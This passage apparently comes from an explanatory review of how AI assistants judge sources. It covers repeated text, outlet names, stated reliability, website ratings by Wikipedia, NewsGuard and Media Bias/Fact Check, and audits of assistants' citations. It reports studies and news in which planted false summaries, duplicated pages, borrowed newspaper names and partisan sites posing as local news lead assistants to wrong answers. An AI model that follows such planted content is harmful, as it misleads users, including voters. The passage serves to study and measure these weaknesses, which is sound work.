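| Support for the social media version | Average shift in preference |
|---|---|
| Two accounts, with a table each | 33.9 points |
| Two accounts, named above a single table | 6.2 points |
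| One account, with its table printed twice | 30.0 points |

The first two arrangements contain the same information, but printing the table twice had more than five times the effect of naming both accounts above one table. Printing one account's table twice adds no evidence, yet it had almost as much effect as adding a second account with its own table. In both arrangements with a repeated table, all 13 models switched away from the government agency. The models were evidently responding much more to repeated text than to the number of sources.

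This fits Germain's suspicion but doesn't confirm it, because web pages seldom repeat each other so exactly. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) tested both identical and reworded reports on two small open-weight models and two of Google's Gemini models. They gave each model reports from invented outlets and asked whether a statement about an invented person was true. The table shows the share of 80 false statements that each model accepted.

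| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three different wordings | Three copies, with a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

The models accepted true statements about invented people at nearly the same rates, because they had no information beyond the reports. Copies strongly affected the two small models. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost everything after one report, so copies could hardly raise its acceptance rate. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rise from 64% to 76% could be due to chance, but it accepted every statement that appeared in three different wordings. Different wording is weak evidence of independence, since anyone can ask a chatbot to rewrite a story.

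The note about a shared source cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance to zero. If the model had counted the three copies as one report, acceptance would have returned to 64%, the rate for a single report, so the note seems to have made it distrust the report altogether. It did better when Metales and colleagues also allowed the answer "Unsure". It then chose "Unsure" for 89% of the statements with one report and for all of those with three copies and the note, so it treated the two cases almost alike. With "Unsure" still allowed but no note, it accepted 59% of the statements with three copies, compared with 11% of those with one report. Real web pages rarely include such a note, so an assistant would usually have to find out for itself that they share a source.

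### Training a model to ignore repeated text

Schuster and colleagues first tried telling the models to assess each source's credibility and disregard simple repetition. This weakened the effect but usually didn't restore the original ranking. They then retrained Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models in their study, using two copies of it. One copy, the teacher, stayed fixed and received each table once. The other, the student, received the same prompt with one table repeated, and was trained until it gave the answers roughly the same probabilities as the teacher did. A smaller part of the training kept the student close to the teacher on prompts without repetition, so that it would keep its existing preferences.

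The training prompts used only newspapers and private individuals as sources, while the test used government agencies and social media accounts. The training, combined with a prompt to consider credibility, also worked on these new source types. When the choice was between a government agency and a repeated table without a source, the effect of repetition fell from 45.9 points to 9.6, but the model's preference for the agency also fell, from 29.6 points to 21.5. When the choice was between the agency and a social media account, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 points to 7.2, and the preference for the agency rose from 3.4 to 9.1.

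A model that learns to disregard a second identical table may also disregard a second source that established the same fact independently. An experiment with identical tables can't measure how often that would happen. The remedy also requires retraining the model, which most businesses that build on a commercial assistant can't do.

All 13 models date from 2024 or early 2025, and the researchers had them choose an answer without reasoning first. The researchers also deliberately made the conflicting facts equally plausible, whereas a real assistant may have to weigh a good source for an unlikely claim against a poor source for a likely one.

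Newer models that search and reason can still follow the worse source. *DRNOISE* (2026) describes a 100-question test of research agents, which are models that search repeatedly before answering. One question asks which supplier held a current safety certificate and delivered all its March shipments on time. Two sets of records lead to Brindle Components, although no single document names it. The researchers then added a trade-magazine review that wrongly named Orison Fabrication. When they added one such false summary for each question, accuracy fell from 96% to 26% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and from 82% to 16% for GPT-5.4. The agents often found the correct records as well, but followed the document that stated an answer outright. On the real web, such a document is often a summary several steps removed from the original observation.

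### Real outlets and websites

Models also prefer some real news outlets over others. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026, *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*) gave 12 models a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning article on each of 3,855 news events. Swapping the outlets' names between the articles noticeably changed which articles the models picked. Telling the models not to favour any outlet had little effect and sometimes strengthened the preference.

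Some of these preferences are reasonable. Models judged the *New England Journal of Medicine* subject by subject, as John Venn wanted, choosing it in 96% of comparisons when the paper was about health but only 19% when it was about computer vision. Other preferences depended on superficial details, such as how a source was named. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name but 53% under its social media handle.

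In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) studied vision-language models, which read images as well as text. They made screenshots of six neutral news articles, changed only the name at the top of the page, and asked the models whether this was a credible news source. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average results correspond to a "yes" probability of about 99.8% for the *New York Times* and 1% for the *National Enquirer*. The scores for the eight outlets correlated at 0.88 with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses news outlets, though eight is too few to estimate the correlation precisely. The *Daily Mail* got about 81%, despite its low rating from Media Bias/Fact Check.

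In a further test with well-sourced and badly sourced versions of the articles, the outlet's name had about 1.8 times as much influence as the evidence in the article. Liao and Cao see this as a failure to weigh evidence. But they asked about the source, not the article's claims, so the name's strong influence is partly to be expected. Asking whether a particular claim was true would be a fairer test.

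Brand preferences can also lead models to make worse choices. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on live web searches for products, hotels and academic papers. The analysis covered pairs of results where the model chose only one and the better result met one more of the user's requirements than the worse one. When the worse result came from a site the model preferred and the better one came from a site it tended to avoid, the model typically chose the worse result 68% of the time. With the sites reversed, it did so 2% of the time.

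Swapping the sites' names on otherwise identical results also changed how often the models chose them. The models may use a site's name to infer details that the search result leaves out. This would explain why the preference weakened when Song and colleagues supplied the missing information.

*Confident but Conflicted* (2026) reports that four models moved further towards clearly false claims as the named source became more authoritative, with the World Health Organization at the top. Some movement would be reasonable if the WHO really had made the claim. But anyone can write "according to the WHO" on a web page, so a model that gives weight to the name without checking the attribution is easy to mislead.

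### When a sensible ranking does not change confidence

A model can rank sources well and still be far too confident in the claim it chooses. Suppose a parenting forum dates a car seat recall to March and an anonymous page dates it to April. An assistant that prefers the forum will answer "March", although neither page is reliable enough to establish that there was a recall. A test that forces a choice between the two dates can't detect this overconfidence.

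A model can also prefer the right source, but much too weakly. Suppose a registry gets 99% of birth dates right and an anonymous account gets 60% right, with independent errors. If they give different dates and one of them must be right, the odds favour the registry by 66 to 1 (0.99 × 0.4 against 0.01 × 0.6), a probability of about 98.5%. A well-calibrated model starting from 50% would show a source preference of 48.5 points. Before the retraining, Gemma-3-4B's preference for government over social media was 3.4 points.

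*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of error in small versions of Qwen and Gemma. The models answered multiple-choice questions with four options, given a hint from a predictor of stated accuracy. If a predictor is right 95% of the time and otherwise picks a wrong option at random, its hint has a likelihood ratio of 57 (0.95 divided by a third of 0.05). For a predictor that is right 5% of the time, the ratio is about 0.16, so its hint should count against the option it suggests. Moving from the worse predictor to the better one should therefore multiply the odds on the suggested option by 361. The odds actually rose about 4.3-fold in Qwen and 1.5-fold in Gemma.

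Both models even moved towards options suggested by a predictor with a stated accuracy of zero. They rightly gave more weight to "a professor" than to "my dog", but the dog's supposed opinion still multiplied the odds on an answer by more than seven.

Larger models differ in how much a source's stated reliability affects them. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, counted how often four models abandoned a correct answer when told that a source had chosen a particular wrong one. Gemma-4-31B switched in 1% of cases when the prompt described the source as 20% reliable and in 59% when it described the source as 90% reliable. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 3% to 20%. Qwen3-32B switched in 27% and 26% of cases, so the stated reliability made almost no difference. GPT-5.4's rate also changed little, from 7% to 10%, but that could be reasonable if it had good grounds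 for its own answer. When the prompt described the source only as "a subject expert", with no name or reliability figure, the four models switched in 41% of cases overall.

A model may also notice that a source is unreliable and rely on it anyway. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) had models estimate a figure from a workplace discussion in which four sources disagreed. In one version, an analyst put customer retention at 49%, while the others averaged about 82%. The analyst's margin of error was impossibly small for the sample size. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the margin suspicious in its reasoning, but still gave the analyst significant weight and estimated 52–55%.

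Pradhan and Goley tried to fix this with a checklist of the exact statistical errors to look for. They conclude that it produced only blanket scepticism, because models that trusted the impossible statistics less also trusted valid ones less. Their figures are somewhat more encouraging. On a scale where 1 means following the analyst completely, Claude Opus 4.5's score fell from 0.67 to 0.28 for impossible statistics and from 0.68 to 0.50 for valid ones. GPT-5.4's fell from 0.48 to 0.26 for impossible statistics and from 0.58 to 0.54 for valid ones. Both models became more discerning, but the checklist helped only because the researchers already knew what was wrong.

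*Label Over Logic?* (2026) reports that three models judging whether arguments contained logical fallacies were about equally confident whichever source label a text carried. Ignoring the source was correct for that task, because an argument's logic doesn't depend on who makes it, but it would be a mistake when judging whether a report of a recall is true.

*Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how firmly models hold an estimate once new evidence arrives. In one experiment, a source with a stated record of accuracy gave the probability that a coin would land heads, and the models then saw actual tosses. A careful reasoner would discount the statement according to the source's record and drop it once the tosses contradicted it. Of the six models the researchers ran themselves, only Qwen3-32B did both.

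In another experiment, they gave models either a list of 64 tosses or a summary of the same results. Both contain the same evidence, so they should be equally hard to overturn. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms close to the correct weight, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 55% to 73% of the weight it gave the list. Some recent models can therefore keep track of how much evidence they have when the prompt states the amount. A web page seldom shows how much evidence is behind it, so an assistant has to estimate how much weight the page deserves before deciding how confident to be.

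## Rating whole websites for reliability

An assistant deciding how much weight to give a page can look up the site's domain rating, a single reliability score for a whole website or news outlet. The best-known raters are Wikipedia's editors, the American company NewsGuard and the free website Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC). A lookup is quick and easy, and one rating covers every page on the site.

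### How raters score a website

Wikipedia's volunteers often disagree about whether an article may cite a particular newspaper or website. To avoid repeating the same arguments, they record the outcomes in a list of "perennial sources". A source normally enters the list after at least two substantial discussions, or after one formal request for comment on the noticeboard where editors debate reliability. Whoever closes a formal discussion weighs the arguments rather than counting votes. Editors may judge a source generally reliable or generally unreliable, or reach no consensus. They can also deprecate a source, which means articles should almost never cite it, or blacklist it, so the software blocks links to it. In 2017 the *Daily Mail* became the first source they deprecated.

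Wikipedia editors can give different parts of an outlet different ratings. They consider *Rolling Stone* generally reliable on culture but generally unreliable in its coverage of politics and society since 2011. They trust articles by *Forbes* staff but not those by outside contributors, and they downgraded the technology site CNET for the period after it began publishing AI-written articles in late 2022. A source's absence from the list is not evidence against it, because it only means that editors have not argued about the source enough to give it an entry. Wikipedia separately requires several high-quality sources for exceptional claims, so one generally reliable source may not be enough.

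NewsGuard employs journalists to check news sites against nine criteria:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Does not repeatedly publish false or egregiously misleading content | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
| Has effective practices for correcting errors | 12.5 |
| Handles the difference between news and opinion responsibly | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
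| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Labels advertising clearly | 7.5 |
| Reveals who is in charge, including conflicts of interest | 5 |
| Names its authors, with contact or biographical details | 5 |

A site needs 60 of the 100 points to pass. It gets either all the points for a criterion or none, which can produce odd totals. A site that repeatedly published falsehoods but met every other standard would score 78, more than the 70 for a scrupulously accurate anonymous blog with no declared owner and no corrections policy. The first site would probably also fail on gathering information responsibly, but it would still pass, with 60.

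Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), founded by Dave Van Zandt in 2015, rates an outlet's factual reporting on a scale from very high to very low and its political bias on a separate scale. It also gives many outlets a credibility rating of high, medium or low. *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) describes this rating as a combination of factual accuracy, bias, and traffic or longevity. An outlet can therefore get a lower credibility rating for being small or new, even if its reporting is accurate.

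The raters mostly agree. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026) cites earlier research that found a correlation of 0.81 between MBFC's ratings and NewsGuard's. This agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because both raters probably rely on many of the same published fact-checks. They can also disagree about major outlets. MBFC gives Fox News low credibility, while NewsGuard has scored it above the pass mark. Wikipedia's editors separately rate Fox News's coverage of politics and science, its other news and its talk shows. Of the three, only Wikipedia's ratings would let an assistant trust a Fox News report of a football score while doubting a talk-show host's account of an election.

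### Audits that rate the sources of AI-generated answers

Researchers use domain ratings to measure how good an assistant's sources are. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2025) tested four assistants on 100 claims that fact-checkers had already investigated, such as the claim that coughing loudly may help during a heart attack. Health, climate change, US politics, the war in Ukraine and local matters in various countries each supplied 20 claims. The researchers put each claim to the assistants in six wordings, three from an imaginary user who wanted to check the claim and three from one who believed it. They then looked up the websites the assistants cited in MBFC's ratings of about 8,000 domains.

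| Assistant | Sources per conversation | Rated credible | Rated non-credible | Conversations with a disinformation source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 75.2% | 2.3% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 15% |
| Perplexity | 6 | 86.3% | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| Qwen Chat | 8 | 80.0% | 1.1% | 4% |

The last column is the most relevant to users. Only about one in 50 of GPT-5's sources had a poor rating, but it cited so many sources that about one conversation in seven included a disinformation site. A single bad source can also influence much of an answer. Qwen Chat seldom cited a bad source, but when it did, about 60% of the factual statements in the answer relied on such sources.

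Some of the worst results were on the war in Ukraine, where Vykopal and colleagues found about 130 citations of disinformation sources across the four assistants. Roughly three-quarters of these were to outlets with ties to Russian propaganda. GPT-4o cited slightly more non-credible sources for the believer than for the checker (2.7% compared with 1.8%), though the margins of error overlap. GPT-5 did better in the 58 of its 600 conversations where it switched itself to a slower "thinking" mode, with 85.8% credible sources instead of 69.8%. Since GPT-5 chose when to switch, some of that gap may reflect the questions rather than the extra thinking.

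These figures probably make the assistants look better than they are. Every claim came from a fact-checker's article, so at least one good page on it existed, which wouldn't be true of a newly invented claim. Between 63% and 90% of the conversations cited a fact-checking site. Vykopal and colleagues also counted all research publications as credible, so citing the Cureus article on bixonimania would have improved an assistant's score.

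About a quarter of GPT-5's sources counted as neither credible nor non-credible. Vykopal and colleagues write that they excluded websites without a rating, but the formula in their appendix gives such sites a score of zero, the same as a "mixed" rating. Some of that quarter may therefore be sites that MBFC has never assessed.

Missing ratings are a bigger problem in ordinary searches. In *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) put 55,936 queries to Google, Bing and six AI search engines: ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity, Grok, Copilot and Google's AI Mode. Most queries were keywords trending in the United States in July and August 2025, or questions Google suggested in response to them. The AI systems cited an average of 4.3 pages per answer, while the traditional search engines listed an average of 10.3 on their first page.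 MBFC had rated only 29% of the websites ChatGPT cited, 16% to 20% of those the other AI systems cited, and 9% of those Bing listed.

MBFC concentrates on news, so it is unlikely to rate a car seat manufacturer or a recall register. If an audit leaves out unrated websites, an assistant can improve its score by replacing poorly rated sources with unrated ones. *WILDSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), an evaluation of how models answer real users' questions, also measures source credibility with MBFC's ratings, so missing ratings could affect its results too.

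The sites that do have ratings can distort an average. Zhang and colleagues converted MBFC's factual ratings to a scale from −10 to 10. Gemini had the lowest average of the eight systems, but 41% of its rated citations were to Wikipedia, which scores −0.9. If the rest averaged 5, Wikipedia would have reduced Gemini's average to 2.6. But one score can't describe millions of articles, some with hundreds of references and some with none. (Wikipedia's editors classify Wikipedia itself as generally unreliable, because anyone can edit it.) Bing had the highest average, largely because 28% of its rated results were pages on bing.com, which scores 6.3. So these rankings are not good evidence of how often Gemini or Bing leads users to false claims.

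Vykopal and colleagues acknowledge that ratings may reflect regional or cultural biases. They asked their questions only in English, although assistants sometimes cited pages in other languages. Local claims had some of the lowest credibility rates, from 66% for Qwen Chat to 79% for Perplexity. We can't tell from the ratings alone whether the assistants found worse sources for these claims or American raters know less about newspapers in Malta or Kenya.

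### Partisan websites that look like local newspapers

Before the November 2026 US midterm elections, NewsGuard tested how often chatbots cited "pink slime" sites, which political groups fund and present as independent local news. Its analysts described the test in Politico, and Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes their article at length. The analysts chose six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites and asked seven chatbots about candidates and issues that the sites had recently covered.

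Of the 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one of these sites. The rate was 70.8% for ChatGPT, 54.2% for Copilot and Perplexity, 50% for Claude, 41.7% for Gemini, 37.5% for Meta AI and 29.2% for Grok. Each chatbot gave only 24 answers, so the difference between Claude and Gemini is two answers. Left-leaning sites appeared about three times as often as right-leaning ones. The analysts think this may be because left-leaning sites publish far more articles.

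The analysts deliberately asked about topics that the sites had covered, so the 48.2% does not apply to election questions in general. More important, only one of the 81 answers that cited a partisan source mentioned that it was partisan. Here, as in the shopping test, the companies that measured the problem also sell protection against it. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), NewsGuard charges $4.95 a month for a browser extension that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini.

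Microsoft said that Copilot bases its answers on high-quality search results and encourages users to check the sources, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. Checking is hard when the source imitates a local newspaper. According to the same article, NewsGuard has counted 1,179 such sites, more than the 937 daily newspapers that Northwestern University counts in the United States.

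NewsGuard's ratings could have identified these 12 sites, since its analysts already knew about them. Newer sites are harder to identify. NPR's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026) describes a network of 37 websites set up on 15 September, all but one within eight minutes. Ten posed as local news outlets, and each promoted one Democratic candidate for Congress. The Kalamazoo Beacon, for example, had published 16 stories, all about the Michigan candidate Sean McCann.

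In late October, when the network was less than two months old, NPR asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Google search 37 questions about the ten races. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 answers. Gemini and Google never did, though Gemini declined to answer seven questions. NPR asked each question only once, so a repeat could give different numbers, but the gap between 19 and zero is too large to be chance. Gemini's result shows that an assistant can avoid such sites, though some questions then go unanswered.

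NPR also asked ChatGPT about five city council candidates in Michigan, and all five answers cited the network. Hardly anyone else writes about such candidates, so a search finds little else. Researchers call this a "data void". Thomas Germain's hot-dog page also succeeded in one. Domain ratings help least in a data void, because the rater may not have heard of the only website on the subject.

Some of the evidence against the Beacon was easy to find without a rating. Its registration date was public, and a glance at its list of articles would have shown that it had only one subject. An assistant that checked both could have answered the question about affordability like this:

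> A website called the Kalamazoo Beacon describes McCann's plan for lowering living costs. The site first appeared in September, and all 16 of its articles are about McCann. I could not find out who runs it.

These facts help a voter more than a score or the word "partisan" because they explain the doubt and the voter can check them. They also don't imply that the article is false. Articles in the network often linked to real congressional votes and mainstream news reports, so the main danger was what they left out about the other candidates.

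The Ballot Brief, an election website that one man built with AI, had similar success. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes Washington Post tests in which ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of election answers and Copilot in 75%. Claude at first relied on voter guides from established nonprofit groups, but in the newspaper's second round of tests it frequently linked to the Ballot Brief too. An audit of an assistant can therefore go out of date quickly.

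### Borrowed names and second-hand addresses

An unreliable site can look trustworthy by using a name that readers already trust. In 2024 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 19 false stories from a network of fake news sites linked to John Mark Dougan, a former Florida sheriff's deputy living in Moscow. According to Futurism's *Top Chatbots are Parroting Russian Propaganda, Report Finds*, the chatbots repeated the stories in about a third of 570 answers. One of the sites was called The Houston Post, the name of a real daily newspaper that closed in 1995.

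A domain rating handles copied websites better than a model's general impression does, because the rating belongs to an exact web address and a copy at another address does not inherit it. A vision-language model that judges a page by the name at the top, like those Liao and Cao tested, can mistake the copy for the original.

A good rating can become outdated when a website's address changes hands. In 2024 *Wired* reported that a Serbian DJ had bought the lapsed address of The Hairpin, a women's website that closed in 2018, and filled it with AI-written articles. Any good rating the original site had earned would have stayed with the address until a rater noticed the change. Ratings should therefore be dated, and an assistant should distrust any rating older than the website's latest change of owner.

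### Language models as raters

New websites appear faster than people can assess them, so researchers have tried to automate the job. Loru and colleagues started with 7,715 English-language news sites, half of which NewsGuard considered reliable, and kept the 2,302 that were still active and had enough text. They gave each site's homepage text to Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 405B and asked whether the site was reliable, without defining "reliable".

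The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the unreliable sites. They did worse on the reliable ones, and GPT-4o mini rated 33% of them unreliable. For the 977 sites that also had ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), the models matched more than 90% of the high and low ratings. They disagreed with each other about the medium-credibility sites. GPT-4o mini called 75% of these unreliable, while Gemini split them almost evenly between reliable and unreliable.

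A model that identifies most unreliable sites can still be a poor filter if it also rejects many reliable ones. Suppose one site in ten is unreliable, and the model rejects 95% of unreliable sites and 33% of reliable ones. Of 1,000 sites, it would correctly reject 95 and wrongly reject 297, so about three-quarters of its rejections would be mistakes.

All three models also wrongly rejected reliable right-leaning sites substantially more often than reliable centrist or left-leaning ones. "Reliable" here means rated reliable by NewsGuard, whose own fairness is disputed. In November 2024 Brendan Carr, a Republican member of the US Federal Communications Commission who soon became its chairman, accused the company of belonging to a "censorship cartel". NewsGuard replies that it applies the same apolitical criteria to every outlet. Loru and colleagues' comparison can't settle who is right, but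 if NewsGuard is biased against conservative outlets, the models were even more biased against them.

The models' explanations suggest what influenced their verdicts. Loru and colleagues asked them for the keywords on each homepage that had mattered. "Trump", "Biden" and "deep state" were common for sites the models rejected, while "local news" was prominent for sites that GPT-4o mini and Llama accepted. The Kalamazoo Beacon and its sister sites would have benefited from their association with local news.

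A model asked to rate a website from its name alone may guess. Eldifrawi and colleagues asked two models to rate gooddaytemple.com, a site with a low MBFC rating. Llama 3.3 also rated it low, but only because it had no information about the site and the name was vague. Gemma 3 rated it medium and described it as a charity in Temple City, California, that gives food and clothing to poor families, publishes a list of its board members and has a four-star rating from a charity evaluator. The researchers concluded that Gemma had made this up. Llama's rating matched MBFC's, but the same reasoning would have produced a low rating for an excellent new website.

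Eldifrawi and colleagues also asked GPT-5.5 to classify 60 websites as high, medium or low credibility from its own knowledge. Half the websites were new, and half were established ones for which the test included only recent articles. GPT-5.5 agreed with MBFC in 56% of cases, while random guessing would score 33%. The researchers' own system, which isn't given the website's name, reached 92%. It uses Llama 3.3 to check each article for factual errors, political bias, propaganda and misleading headlines, and gives recent articles more weight. A decision tree, a series of yes-or-no rules learned from other websites' MBFC ratings, then turns the results into a rating for the site.

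GPT-5.5 scored only 59% on the researchers' full set of 300 websites when they gave it each site's name and up to five articles, so reading the articles alone does not explain their system's better result. Their system had the advantage of learning from MBFC's ratings, and part of its success comes from imitating MBFC well. If MBFC is wrong about a type of website, the system will probably be wrong too.

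The system's mistakes came from websites with few articles. Unlike MBFC, it gave Fox News high credibility, because the researchers had only one neutral and accurate article from the site. For a site called act.tv, they had one article from 2025 and four from 2016. The system gives an article from the latest year a weight of 1 and one from nine years earlier a weight of 1/10, so the 2025 article accounted for 71% of the total weight. The model misjudged that article, so the whole site got the wrong rating. The system made no such mistakes on sites with eight or more articles, but waiting for eight articles would let a hoax site publish seven before it was rated.

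Asking several models to rate a website is less useful than it seems. Eldifrawi and colleagues cite an earlier test by Yang and Menczer, in which nine models' ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with each other but only about 0.50 with human experts' ratings. The models evidently share many of their errors, so agreement among three of them is much weaker evidence than agreement among three independent raters.

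### Correct outsiders

Critics object that domain ratings favour established institutions. NewsGuard gives points for named staff and correction policies, and MBFC for traffic or longevity. Someone who starts a blog because the newspapers have missed a story may have none of these. Eliot Higgins was an unemployed blogger when he began identifying weapons in online videos of the Syrian civil war. In early 2013 he noticed that rebels had weapons from the former Yugoslavia, and the *New York Times* then reported that Saudi Arabia had paid for the shipments. An assistant that ignored unrated blogs would have missed the story until the newspaper confirmed it.

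Defenders of ratings can reply that a rating is only a starting expectation, which direct evidence can override. Higgins linked to the videos, so anyone who knew the weapons could check his identifications. Suppose such a video is 50 times as likely to exist if the blogger's claim is true as if it is false. The table shows how checking the video would change confidence in the claim for two websites with different records on such claims.

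| Share of the site's similar claims that are true | Probability before checking the video | Probability after checking |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 96% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.5% |

The better record makes a difference of 50 percentage points before the check and fewer than four afterwards. Evidence can also override a good rating, as the preprint's mention of "made-up individuals" should have done for the claim about bixonimania in Cureus.

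The reply works only if the assistant looks at the evidence. If a developer uses ratings to remove websites from the search results, the model never sees the blogger's videos, and a low rating becomes final. It is better to keep the page and use both the rating and how surprising the claim is to decide how much checking the claim needs.

Many outsiders offer nothing to check. An anonymous page about a car seat recall may have no photograph, document or model number, so the website's record is almost the only evidence of the page's reliability. Outsiders who are right will therefore sometimes be ignored.

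## Grading the cited page and checking that it supports the claim

A rating for a whole website can't distinguish its careful articles from its careless ones. An assistant, or someone auditing it, can instead test the cited page for its quality as a source and for whether it supports the claim. People can't read hundreds of thousands of cited pages, so researchers usually run both tests with an LLM judge, a language model that grades text against written criteria.

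### Eight scores for a page

*SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) graded 3,996 web pages that 12 systems returned for 100 queries. Twenty queries came from each of five existing collections, which cover shopping requests, multi-step factual questions, claims to verify, debatable issues, and questions from the forum Quora. Eight of the systems were language models with web search, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The others were Google and three AI search services (Exa, Tavily and Gensee).

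Each page gets a score from 1 to 5 on eight criteria. Three concern its content: relevance to the question, factual accuracy and objectivity. The other five are freshness, author accountability, openness about ownership, the authority of the domain, and a clear layout without intrusive advertising. The overall score gives each content criterion one and a half times the weight of the others:

overall score = 100 × (1.5 × sum of the three content scores + sum of the other five) / 47.5

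Suppose a parent asks whether a recall covers a car seat made in April. The assistant cites an article in a consumer magazine, which states that the recall covers only seats made before January. In fact it covers every seat made up to June. A well-informed judge who followed the SourceBench criteria might grade the article like this:

| Criterion | What the judge finds | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | A direct answer to the question | 5 |
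| Factual accuracy | A false and dangerous cut-off date | 1 |
| Objectivity | A professional, journalistic tone | 4 |
| Freshness | An update last month | 5 |
| Author accountability | A named engineer with a linked biography | 5 |
| Ownership | An address, a phone number and the names of the managers | 5 |
| Domain authority | A major magazine, more than ten years old | 5 |
| Layout | Banner advertisements that don't cover the text | 4 |

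The content scores add up to 10 and the others to 24, so the overall score is 100 × (15 + 24) / 47.5, or 82.1. That is higher than the average scores of 10 of the 12 systems in the study, yet a parent who believed the article would keep using a dangerous seat.

The judge may also fail to notice the mistake. The SourceBench prompt includes the page's text and instructions for scoring it, but no instruction to check other sources. Only pages that cite primary sources, such as government records, are supposed to get a 5 for accuracy. If the article links to the regulator's notice but misreports the date, a judge who doesn't know about the recall could easily give it a 5, which would raise the overall score to 94.7. The accuracy score therefore partly measures how well a page documents its claims, which is useful but doesn't establish that they are correct.

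A developer can set a minimum score for each criterion that matters to the question, so that high scores on other criteria can't make up for a disqualifying one. An old date could disqualify a page about a recall but not an essay by Hume, and clumsy advertising should rarely disqualify anything. A minimum won't catch a false date if the judge has given it a 5.

Some of the instructions also favour the wrong pages. Any government or university address gets a 5 for domain authority, so a student's homepage on a university server would too. The judge marks down the relevance of texts shorter than 300 characters unless they answer the question perfectly, although entries in a recall register are often that short. It also has to assess the layout from the extracted text alone, using signs such as the repeated word "advertisement".

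### How well the judge matched people

Jin and colleagues tested a language model, Qwen-Plus, as a judge of web pages by comparing its scores for 45 pages with the average scores of two graduate students. The model's prompt included some graded pages as examples. Its average error ranged from 0.37 points for factual accuracy to 0.91 for freshness. The researchers describe all the errors as within 0.5 points, but they report larger ones for relevance (0.56), ownership (0.54) and freshness. They also used the same 45 pages to choose the examples, so the model may do worse on other pages.

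GPT-5 came first with 89.1 points and led on six of the eight criteria. The other 11 systems scored between 78.3 and 83.4, with Google seventh. On the original five-point scale, this range is only about 0.2 points. Averaging over hundreds of pages per system removes most of the judge's random errors, but it does not remove any consistent bias, such as a preference for formal pages over plain ones. GPT-5's lead is probably real, but the order of the other systems is much less certain.

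Gensee came third, and one of the researchers, Yiying Zhang, is affiliated with the company behind it. It ranked this high because content has extra weight in the score. Gensee found the most relevant pages, but they often came from less accountable publishers. If all eight criteria counted equally, it would be fifth, though by a tiny margin.

The researchers also tested two versions of the Chinese model DeepSeek, one of which reasons before answering. The version without reasoning scored 70.1 with the search tool Tavily and 76.0 with Gensee. The reasoning version scored 75.8 with Tavily. Jin and colleagues conclude that better search can replace reasoning and even outperform it. The 0.2-point gap is too small to show that better search outperforms reasoning, and applying the weights from the main ranking to the published scores reverses the order. But switching from Tavily to Gensee clearly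 improved the sources for the version without reasoning.

Good sources didn't guarantee good answers. GPT-4o had the fourth-highest source score overall but the lowest score on the multi-step factual questions, where only 5% of its answers exactly matched the correct one. SourceBench grades pages without looking at the answer, so an assistant could score very well by citing excellent pages for claims those pages don't contain.

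### Three checks on a citation

Checking that a page supports a claim requires a separate test, which compares the sentence in the answer with the page it cites. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 language models on research questions that require many searches. Each model wrote a report with links, and a program paired the links with the sentences they were meant to support. Each pair then went through three checks.

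The first check is whether the link works. In the second, an LLM judge decides whether the page is about the same topic as the sentence. In the third, a judge decides whether the page supports the sentence's specific facts, numbers and dates. If a sentence gives June as the end of a recall period, a working page about the recall passes the first two checks, but it passes the third only if it also gives June. A page fails the third check if it contradicts the fact, omits it or leaves the judge uncertain.

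The table shows eight of the models.

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page bears out the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
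| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

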